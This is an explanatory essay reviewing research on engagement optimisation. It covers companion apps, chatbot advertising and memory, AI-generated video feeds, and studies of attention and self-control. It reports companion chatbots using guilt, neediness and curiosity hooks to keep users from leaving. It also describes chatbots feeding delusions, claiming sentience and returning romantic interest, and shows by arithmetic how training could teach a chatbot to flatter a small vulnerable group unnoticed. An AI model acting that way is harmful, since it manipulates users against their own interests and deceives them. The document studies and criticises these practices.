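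Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Many people say goodbye at the end of a conversation with one, as they would with a person, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11% and 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

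The researchers then tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play a human user, exchange four messages with a companion and say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and checked whether the reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
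| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companion apps can evidently operate without manipulative replies.

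The audit can't show why the other apps produced clingy goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. But a language model could also have picked them up from romantic fiction. The researchers sampled popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so users may have helped select the clingy ones by talking to them more. Chai, which had published its method for lengthening conversations two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five.

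An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether such replies work. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After a polite goodbye from the chatbot, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. All five manipulative replies increased both figures. The most effective, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people chatting for 98 seconds, and they sent 3.6 messages. The paper summarises the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. In absolute terms, the increase was about 80 seconds and three or four messages, which is small for one conversation but could add up for someone who says goodbye every night.

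The researchers analysed participants' ratings of how they had felt. Curiosity explained the extra engagement after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many kept replying out of politeness. All of these people would be counted as more engaged under a metric based on the number of messages.

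The participants were paid and had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how someone with a long attachment to a companion would react. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. A company that measured retention over months might therefore drop these replies, while one that measured session length would probably keep them. Both might have less reason to drop the curiosity hook, which held people longest and provoked the fewest negative reactions.

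### Which messages come before long conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected much longer chat histories from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, often by feeding delusions. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as flattery, declarations of love and claims by the chatbot to be sentient. They checked a sample of 560 labels by hand and agreed with 77.9% of them. They then estimated how many messages usually followed each type of message, allowing for how far through the conversation it came.

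Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or described the user's ideas as very important.

These correlations don't show that declarations of love prolong conversations. Someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to declare love and to keep talking. Users and chatbots also influence each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. A chatbot that returns affection might be lengthening the conversation, or it might be following the user's lead in one that would have been long anyway.

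The 19 users are also far from typical. They volunteered or came through a support group because something had gone wrong, and the study has no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without harm. Moore and colleagues note that AI companies often say they don't optimise for time spent. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether this is true, since a model can learn to be affectionate from users' ratings without being rewarded for longer chats.

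### Advertising, memory and unprompted messages

Until 2026 OpenAI made money from ChatGPT mainly through subscriptions and business customers. When a subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, each extra message adds to OpenAI's computing costs and brings in no direct revenue. OpenAI still wants subscribers to come back, because those who stop using ChatGPT will eventually cancel. But it has no obvious reason to want them to talk for longer than they need to.

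Most ChatGPT users don't subscribe. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives a reported figure of 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers in October 2025, about 4% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in the United States to adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. It keeps ads away from subjects such as health and politics, and free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

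ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By October it operated in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the figure had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised figure scales recent sales up to a full year, so one taken just after a shopping holiday probably overstates annual revenue.

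OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a technical design that fits the first claim. In this design, one system writes the answer while a separate one searches for suitable ads, using a language model that reads the chat and suggests candidates.

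Keeping the ad system separate addresses the worry that a sponsor might slant an answer, but longer and more frequent conversations now create more chances to show an ad. YouTube gave the same reason for favouring watch time in 2012. Whether this incentive affects the model depends on what OpenAI rewards in training and which metrics decide its A/B tests, and the separation doesn't affect either.

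The separation also applies only to ChatGPT's own answers. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business, so the advertiser has an interest in the conversation itself.

Anthropic took the opposite position in a Super Bowl commercial with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." According to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here*, Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions. He has a point about access, since somebody has to pay for free users. Without ads, a company isn't paid directly for extra conversation, but if it relies on subscriptions, it still needs people to return.

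In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a process that summarises past conversations in the background and updates itself, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026). This spares people from explaining their job or their allergies again. It could also give a chatbot the kind of information about users that the chatbot in the simulations needed to treat vulnerable people differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

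Advertising can draw on the same information. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may use information from outside the current chat to choose ads if a user leaves ad personalisation on. If the user turns it off, ChatGPT uses only the current chat to choose them.

Less is known about messages that chatbots send without being asked. *OpenAI's 2026* (Arnould, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Varun Shetty, an OpenAI vice president, described plans to turn ChatGPT from a tool that answers prompts into an assistant that anticipates what people need. A reminder that a passport is about to expire would save most people trouble. A message asking how yesterday's argument ended might also be welcome, but it would work as a push notification too, and a company could test it as Duolingo tested its reminders, by counting how many people came back.

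## How optimising interaction differs from optimising content

Consider again the man who tells a chatbot that he is thinking of quitting his job. A newspaper column about career changes gives him the same words as every other reader. A feed can choose among thousands of videos on the subject, and if he lingers on one about burnout, it will show him more like it. A chatbot can ask how long his savings would last, recall that he dislikes his manager and draft his resignation letter. Feeds of AI-generated video fall between the ordinary feed and the chatbot:

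| | One item for everyone | Personalised selection | AI-generated video feed | Reply composed for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can vary | One version for all readers | Which existing items appear, and in what order | Also the script, images, sound and style | Every word, plus tone, persona, timing and follow-up questions |
| What the system learns per minute | Almost nothing about any one reader | Several swipes, pauses or taps | The same reactions, which can also shape new videos | A message or two in the user's own words, often with reasons |
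| Who wrote the material | An author or publisher | Other users, publishers and advertisers | A model, from someone's prompt or a predicted interest | A model, in answer to the user |
| Whether others can see it | Yes | Usually each item, but not the whole feed | Sometimes | Only if the user shares it |
| How an outsider could audit it | Read it | Use test accounts or donated histories | Do the same, and save the videos | Run test conversations or collect donated chats |

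The feed collects reactions faster than a chatbot does. When videos average 20 seconds, it records the man's response to three of them in a minute, while he might send a chatbot one message. But that message could be "I'd leave tomorrow if we didn't have a baby coming", which a feed could work out only after a great many swipes, if at all. The chatbot can also use what he wrote without retraining, for example by mentioning the baby in its next reply.

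Other people can see most of the posts in a user's feed and argue with them, even though no one else sees that exact feed. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of OpenAI's video app Sora, describes viewers acting as "amateur critics" who worked out together whether objects in a clip moved as real ones would. Other people can't comment on a chatbot's private reply unless the user shows it to them.

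Privacy also makes auditing harder. Suppose a chatbot treats 2% of its users differently. An auditor who collects chats from 35 random users has about an even chance of including one of them, and needs about 150 users for a 95% chance. Even then, the auditor would have one unusually warm conversation and no record of how the chatbot would have answered someone else. The auditor can get that comparison by sending the same question from test accounts with different histories, but only by guessing correctly which histories matter.

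Auditors cannot get some chats from the company because the company cannot see them. In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that WhatsApp and the Meta AI app now offered conversations with Meta's assistant "that even Meta can't see" (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). This is good for privacy and presumably keeps those chats out of training, but auditors would have to rely on users who had saved their own chats.

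### Feeds that make their own videos

A feed of AI-generated videos can use an ordinary recommender. On Sora, which OpenAI released in September 2025, users typed prompts, a model made the videos, and a recommender chose which ones to show. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract.

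When OpenAI launched Sora, it said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". It favoured videos that seemed likely to inspire the viewer to make one, and it planned to poll users about their well-being. OpenAI was still seeking engagement, but in the form of posts and remixes rather than viewing time. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) also lists a user's ChatGPT history among the signals that could personalise the feed, unless the user turned this off, so something a person had told a chatbot in private could affect which videos they saw.

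Sora closed in April 2026. Monthly downloads had fallen from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to ForkLog. This is poor evidence that a feed can't survive without optimising for watch time. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, has gone further than Sora by generating advertisements from what it infers about its users. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three models. The first uses a user's history to predict what she will want next, as two sets of codes, one for subject matter and one for style, such as rhythm and mood. The second turns the codes and the product details into a shot-by-shot script. The third plans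 the images, sound and effects, using video-generation tools. The paper's example user is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care and good-value shopping.

Kuaishou trains these models mainly on user feedback, including clicks, likes and purchases. Because purchases are rare and slow to arrive, the reward also includes predictions from the platform's ranking models. The video-making model loses reward if a video falls below minimum standards for quality or for matching the user's interests. On X, a user's reactions affect which posts rank first, but at Kuaishou they also affect what goes into the video.

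Kuaishou's system predicts a user's interests in about a tenth of a second but takes about three minutes to produce a video, so it doesn't yet make one while she waits. Instead, it stores finished videos by their codes. If no stored video matches her subject codes, the system shows her the closest one available and adds the missing one to a queue. Other people with the same codes can get the same video, so Kuaishou is making videos for narrow types of people rather than for individuals.

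In a live test, the full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than one that chose from existing advertisements. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that video generation accounts for only about half of the increase, although they present it as the cause. The new codes had already raised revenue by 0.90% when the system used them only to choose existing advertisements, so generating videos and the training that went with it added about 1%. That is a useful gain for a large advertising business, but it is weak evidence of how much people would watch a generated feed.

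Meta has similar plans for ordinary posts. Zuckerberg told investors in July that its new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and creators. According to Fortune (2026), he had predicted in January that people would soon open Meta's apps and find "an AI that understands you". These are a chief executive's forecasts, and the three-minute wait at Kuaishou shows one obstacle. If that wait fell to a second, a feed could create each video in response to how the user watched the last one, much as a chatbot composes its next reply.

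### Flattering two users in a hundred

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs. It can give a candid reply that raises the risks or a flattering one that praises their courage, and users score the reply from 0 to 1. Of the 100, 98 prefer candour and two prefer flattery:

| Policy | Score from each of the 98 | Score from each of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid to everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
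| Flattering to everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Flattering only to the two | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

If the company had to choose one reply for everyone, it would choose the candid one, which has a much higher average score. Flattering only the two raises the average by 0.012. If the scores are chances of a thumbs-up, an A/B test would need about 18,000 ratings in each group to detect that difference reliably. A large company can easily collect that many, but the result would look like a slightly better chatbot, and the company would probably launch it.

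Training reinforces the targeted policy even though that policy barely changes the average score. In conversations with the 2 users in 100 it targets, flattery scores 0.6 higher than candour, and training strengthens whatever scores higher in that kind of conversation. Because such conversations are rare, the policy is learned more slowly, but it is still learned. Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained on simulated users learned to single out a group of this size. Unlike with the GPT-4o update, the other 98 users would have nothing to notice.

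The chatbot does have to identify the two users. Flattering one of them gains 0.6 and flattering anyone else loses 0.6, so flattery has an expected gain only when the user is more likely than not to be one of the two. The odds of that start at 1 to 49. Three independent signs, each four times as common among the two as among the rest, would multiply the odds by 64, raising them to 64 to 49. A user might provide all three in a few minutes by mentioning that he has nobody else to ask, that his family is against the idea and that he has already written the letter. A chatbot with memory can also collect them over several weeks.

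This arithmetic alone doesn't make the targeting harmful. If the two users prefer a gentler tone, a chatbot that adapts to them is better than one that doesn't, and a good teacher does the same with pupils. The harm comes when the score is a bad proxy for the user's interests. For example, the two may be unable to afford to lose their jobs and regret the decision in six months, but their scores are recorded on the day of the chat.

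A personalised feed can target the same two people, but only with items that already exist. Suppose the best available video praises people who quit, without mentioning this man's job or his manager, and the two would score it 0.5. Showing it to them raises the average by 0.004, to 0.794, which is a third of the chatbot's gain of 0.012. A feed that can generate videos could get closer to the full gain.

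### From attention to attachment

Some writers think that chatbots are creating a new kind of market. In the "attention economy", named after the scarcity Simon described, platforms compete for people's time and sell access to it. Bozdağ (2025), in *The AI-mediated intimacy economy*, describes a shift to an "intimacy economy", in which people exchange personal and emotional data for experiences that suit their emotional needs. The Center for Humane Technology, which has long campaigned against engagement-driven social media, claims in *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) that companies are now commodifying people's "capacity for human connection and bonding". Its evidence comes from the researcher Zak Stein's analysis of dozens of cases in which people came to harm, so it can't show how often attachment turns out badly.

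*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) develops the argument in more detail for companion apps. It describes an "engagement-wellbeing paradox" in which people download the app to feel less lonely, but the company can earn more if they stay lonely enough to need it. The attachment is one-sided, since the company can change the companion's personality whenever it likes. Time with an undemanding companion may also leave users less practised at friendships with people, which take more effort.

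Replika shows how strong users' attachment can be. When its maker, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so upset that moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide prevention information. The example is weaker evidence that fostering attachment is a business strategy, because Luka was damaging an attachment it could have kept charging for.

The distinction between attention and attachment is clearest in how companies get paid. Advertisers pay for users' time, while a subscription company mainly needs users not to cancel, and attachment is one reason they might not. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. Someone who talks for an hour a day would then bring in $4.50 a month instead of 90 cents. A subscription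 company that added advertising would have reason to want both users' attachment and their time.

For now, the attachment business is an addition to a much larger attention business that is still growing, and it is too early to say that one is replacing the other. Advertising in Meta's apps brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and was growing by 27% a year. Time spent on Instagram was also growing by at least 10% a year.

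Sceptics can also point out that much chatbot use is practical. OpenAI has been moving at least part of its business in that direction. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productivity and would focus on coding and business users. Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose chatbots out of their argument because the financial incentives are so different. Their case therefore doesn't automatically extend to ChatGPT, although they made it before OpenAI began showing ads there.

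However, people who start using a chatbot for practical tasks can come to use it for personal matters. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted into talking about relationships and distress, often without noticing. Because the study recruited people who already used chatbots this way, it doesn't measure how common the drift is. But even 1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would be 8 million people, and in the worked example the preferences of the 98 did not protect the other two.

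Subscriptions reward whatever makes people unwilling to cancel. The argument that they reward usefulness is right about some products. A programmer, for example, will probably cancel a coding tool that stops saving her time. But Muldoon and Parke report that companion apps, the critics' main example, also get most of their revenue from subscriptions, and a companion can make users unwilling to cancel by telling them how much it would miss them.

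A good answer can also shorten a visit. Someone who asks whether his passport is valid for a trip leaves once he has the answer, so a chatbot that maximised messages per conversation would do better by being vague. A chatbot that maximised messages per week could do better by being clear. If clear answers take two messages and bring him back ten times, they produce 20 messages, while vague answers that take six messages and bring him back three times produce 18. This is a good reply to the critics when the user's question has an answer, but it works less well when the user is lonely, because the chatbot never finishes answering him.

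The strongest objection is that feeds were already personal. Instagram now runs every public post in its main feed and Reels through a language model that analyses features such as topic and tone, and users can tell the recommender in writing what they want to see. Recommenders might also change people's tastes, as the simulations of preference shift suggested. If an intimacy economy means using detailed personal knowledge to decide what someone sees, it began well before chatbots. But people also confide in chatbots and get answers written for them. Meta wants to offer that too, and Zuckerberg told investors that it would soon have agents working around the clock to improve "your life, your health, your relationships, your finances".

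## What the evidence shows about attention and self-control

Complaints that feeds damage attention can refer to several things. A student revising for an exam needs what psychologists call sustained attention to keep her mind on the page, and prospective memory to remember to ring the dentist at three. She also needs self-control to end a five-minute TikTok break on time. Other complaints are about public attention, such as whether people follow a scandal at the exam board for a week or forget it by the next morning. Evidence about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others, since someone could lose an hour to TikTok every night and still concentrate well in the library.

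### What the correlations show

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence on focus. It combined 71 studies of short-form video, covering 98,299 participants. People who used short-form video more tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (r = −0.41). The correlation was −0.34 for cognition as a whole and −0.21 for mental health.

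The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. An r of −0.38 is a moderate link. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who watch more than the median have below-median attention, and about 38% have above-median attention. With no relationship, each figure would be 50%.

Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* that the cognitive results rest on only 14 of the 71 studies, and that all 14 are from China. According to the website Silicon Canals, most of the 14 used people's ratings of their own attention and self-control instead of tests.

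The results also depended on how researchers measured video use. Cognition had a correlation of −0.20 with time spent watching, −0.37 with scores on addiction questionnaires and −0.55 with emotional attachment to the apps. Brown argues that if the videos themselves were causing the harm, the hours should matter more. The argument is reasonable, but people are bad at estimating their hours. If their estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with their actual hours, a real correlation of −0.40 will appear as −0.20. The addiction questionnaires may instead inflate the correlation. They include questions about loss of control, and many of the cognitive measures include questions about self-control, so the same self-reported problem can affect both scores.

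Even a perfectly measured correlation between short-video use and attention can't show which one influences the other. Short videos may wear down people's focus, or people who already struggle to focus may find a feed harder to leave. A stressful year could also make someone both more distracted and more inclined to spend time on TikTok. Each of these would produce the same negative correlation, and all three could be true at once.

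The studies do little to separate these explanations. Nguyen and colleagues report that 87% were correlational and that only about 10% accounted for people's other social media use. They cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who ran both a one-off survey and a longer experiment. In the survey, people who watched more short video had poorer sustained attention, but the experiment found no significant change after people watched it. That is what one would expect if distractible people were simply drawn to the videos, though one null result doesn't prove there is no effect.

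The evidence on young people is also weak. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and found that heavy use was associated with more inattention and impulsivity. But 88% of the studies measured people only once, and none used records from people's phones. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30. The studies' thresholds for excessive use ranged from two to seven hours a day.

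Studies that record brain activity have the same weakness. In one study in the review, 14 Austrian students who said they watched more than four hours of short video a day had a weaker brain response to rare images than 15 lighter users. Nobody recorded the heavy users' brain activity before they started watching, so the difference may have existed already.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

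Experiments can settle the direction of causation, because participants are randomly assigned to change their behaviour. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users and asked them to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls, texts and the internet on other devices still worked. Half started immediately and the other half started two weeks later.

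Participants took a five-minute attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. They watched a stream of pictures, 90% of cities and 10% of mountains, and had to press a key for cities but not for mountains. The task is dull, and people can easily start pressing for every picture. The score combines missed cities and wrong presses for mountains.

| | Start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
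|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in weeks 1 and 2 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Blocked in weeks 3 and 4 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Each group improved during its own two weeks without mobile internet. The waiting group took the test twice without improving, so practice probably doesn't explain the gains. Across both groups the improvement was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Castelo and colleagues compare it to reversing ten years of age-related decline, which makes it sound much larger. Improvement was far from certain for any individual. In the first group, 59% scored higher after the block, but so did 46% of the people who were still waiting.

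The first group's own ratings of how often their attention lapsed improved by 0.79 standard deviations, over three times the improvement in their test scores. The waiting group also reported fewer lapses after two weeks, although their phones worked as usual and their test scores hadn't improved. Simply taking part in a study about phones seems to make people feel more attentive, which is a reason to be wary of the self-ratings behind most of the correlations.

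Only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. The researchers rightly didn't exclude the others for falling short. But many people dropped out or did the test carelessly, and the main comparison uses only the 244 or so with valid scores from all three tests. People who finished the study started with better attention than those who left. Also, 83% of participants already wanted to use their phones less, so the results may not apply to people who are happy with their habits.

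I would be wrong to read the trial as a test of TikTok or Instagram, and the researchers don't present it as one.

The block also removed work email, news, maps and games. Participants spent about two and a half fewer hours a day on their phones, and more time with other people, exercising and outdoors. Neither these changes nor sleep explained the improvement in attention, so it is unclear which part of the block mattered.

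### Forgotten intentions

A laboratory experiment offers more direct evidence about the design of particular apps. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people a task that required them to remember to carry out a planned action. They interrupted the task with a break, which people spent on TikTok, Twitter or YouTube, or doing nothing. Afterwards, only the TikTok group was significantly worse at remembering what they had meant to do.

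Chiossi and colleagues attribute the effect to the combination of short videos and rapid switching between subjects. That fits the results, since Twitter offers quick switching without much video, and YouTube offers video with less switching. But the apps also differ in how they choose content and how absorbing it is. The 60 participants were split into four groups of about 15, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also measured memory straight after a break. It can explain why someone picks up her phone to check a train time and puts it down without checking, but it can't show whether years of TikTok make people more forgetful in general.

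### Are attention spans shrinking?

Claims about a long decline in attention often go back to Gloria Mark, who has studied office workers' use of screens since 2003. Eliav (2026) summarises her figures in *The Cognitive Divergence*. Workers stayed on one screen for an average of about 150 seconds in 2004, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds between 2016 and 2020.

These figures measure how often people switch, which may have little to do with how long they could concentrate if they tried. An accountant who moves between a spreadsheet and an invoice every 30 seconds may be concentrating hard. Mark's team also changed its method, first using observers with stopwatches and later software that logs every change of window, which may catch brief switches that an observer would miss.

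The timing is also evidence against blaming short video. Nearly three quarters of the fall had happened by 2012 and the rest by about 2016, two years before TikTok's global launch. The average then stayed level while TikTok spread around the world. Mark describes the plateau as a new equilibrium.

Eliav nevertheless estimates that the amount of text people can take in during one reading task fell by almost 90% between 2004 and 2026. He multiplies reading speed by the time people spend on a document and by a factor for how well they understand it. He takes reading speed from a large body of research but assumes the other two, including that reading time per document halved after 2020, when Mark's data end. The estimate therefore can't be evidence that attention has continued to decline. He also mentions Microsoft Canada's widely repeated 2015 claim that attention spans had fallen by a third,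 but sensibly doesn't rely on it, because critics found that the report mixed different kinds of measurement.

### How long the public stays interested

The evidence of a speed-up is better for public topics. *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) found that hashtags stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. It found a similar acceleration in cinema ticket sales and in phrases from a century of books, but not in scientific papers or on Wikipedia.

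They explain it with a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention and people tire of each one as they consume it. In this model, stories can fade faster without any change in people's ability to concentrate. For example, if people lose interest in a story after about 40 posts, it lasts four days when they read ten posts a day about it and two days when they read 20.

Ranking may add to this by promoting whatever is already popular, but it can't have started the trend. Twitter didn't rank its main feed until 2016, and the acceleration in books began long before there were feeds. A shorter run isn't always a loss, since people might learn as much about a story in 12 hours as they used to in 18. It matters more for subjects such as a public inquiry, where the important facts come out after the hashtag has stopped trending.

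### Why people stay longer than they want to

For self-control, a useful starting point is the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. A user's expected gain from a visit is

gain = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item, W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, q is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The first part of the formula covers the items she wants to see, and the second is what she loses by watching more after she has had enough.

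If a platform raises p and changes nothing else, the user always loses. But videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too, and the model allows for this. Suppose q is 0.5, W is 1, and the value of an item rises with its pull, so that v = 1.5 + 2p:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Value of each item she wants (v) | Items per visit | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
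| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 6 | 0.2 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.5, her visits get longer and she is better off. When it rises to 0.8, they get longer again and almost all of her gain disappears. If p goes much above 0.8, she would lose by visiting at all, so she quits. Her visits are therefore longest at the point where she gains nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues call quitting in this way going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

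The model assumes that people can predict how their visits will turn out. It also leaves out habit, so in the model today's visit doesn't make tomorrow's harder to resist.

### Testing habits and limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for habit and poor self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American Android users. For three weeks, they paid some participants to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests that part of people's normal use was habit.

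The economists gave other participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no reward for using it. Those participants cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Someone in full control of her time has no reason to restrict herself in advance, so this is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to. The economists also estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but that figure depends on their model of how people make choices, so I'd put more weight on the 22-minute reduction.

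 That is because the fall in use comes straight from the phones' own records.

In two experiments from 2026, researchers interrupted people while they scrolled. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) followed 104 people for a week as they used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, an app did one of three things at random: it showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually covered the screen in dark spots, or vibrated more and more insistently.

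The median time people took to stop was 7 seconds with the pop-up, 28 seconds with vibration and 56 seconds with the spots. People can evidently stop quickly when prompted, which fits the idea that, on reflection, they already wanted to stop and needed an opportunity to do so. The pop-up worked best for the most impulsive participants.

However, the study had no condition without an interruption, so it can't show how many people would have stopped anyway. Participants also earned about 50 pence for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only once they stopped scrolling. This gave them a small reason to stop, but it was the same for all three interruptions, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. In about 14% of cases, people started another long scrolling session within five minutes. The app didn't record sessions shorter than 15 minutes, so the true rate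 of return was probably higher.

In *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 84 people watched YouTube Shorts in a laboratory for up to half an hour. After every 20 videos, a five-second interruption showed them their own face on camera, a selfie taken earlier, their name or a black screen, depending on their group. The black screen was meant as the control, but that group watched about 57 videos, similar to the camera (61) and selfie (54) groups, while the group shown their names watched 94.

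The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing their reflection in the black screen and realising what they were doing. Several participants said so in interviews, but the groups didn't differ on a questionnaire about self-awareness. The video counts are also ambiguous, because the groups may have differed partly in how fast they swiped, and not only in how soon they stopped. Somebody who watches 94 videos in half an hour spends about 19 seconds on each, while somebody who watches 57 spends about 32.

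### The argument over "addiction"

Psychologists disagree about whether anyone can be addicted to social media. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi sets out both positions in a newsletter that Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes. Researchers who favour the term point to loss of control, symptoms like withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Opponents reply that the evidence of real dependency is weak, relies on self-reports and often fails to replicate. They add that many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they had other problems first.

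Nesi thinks the word "addiction" may be right for a small number of people whose use seriously damages their lives and who can't stop, but is wrong for the vast majority. She also argues that calling everyone an addict weakens the case against the platforms, because it shifts attention from their design to diagnosing individuals. Techdirt uses her view to criticise recent court verdicts against Meta and YouTube, but her argument is about using the word precisely and isn't a defence of the companies.

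Some of the disagreement comes from using "addiction" in two senses. When Allcott and his co-authors write about digital addiction, they mean that use today increases use tomorrow and that people consume more than they would choose to in advance. An ordinary user who wastes 20 minutes a day fits that description but doesn't have the serious impairment a clinician looks for. So self-control problems can affect a large share of social media use even if few users are addicts in the medical sense. Questionnaires add to the confusion, since a high score on an addiction scale isn't a diagnosis.

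The choice of word matters less for judging engagement optimisation than it does in court. If a company's ranking system causes 100 million people to each spend 20 unwanted minutes a day on its platform, together they lose about 33 million hours a day, even if none of them needs treatment.

### Is it the ranking?

None of these experiments changed what a ranking system was designed to maximise. Castelo and colleagues removed internet access from phones, and Allcott and colleagues reduced the use of whole apps. Chiossi and colleagues compared apps that differ in many ways at once. The interruption studies left the feed as it was and changed what happened around it. All of these experiments would probably have produced similar results if the feeds had shown popular videos in random order, as long as people still wanted to watch.

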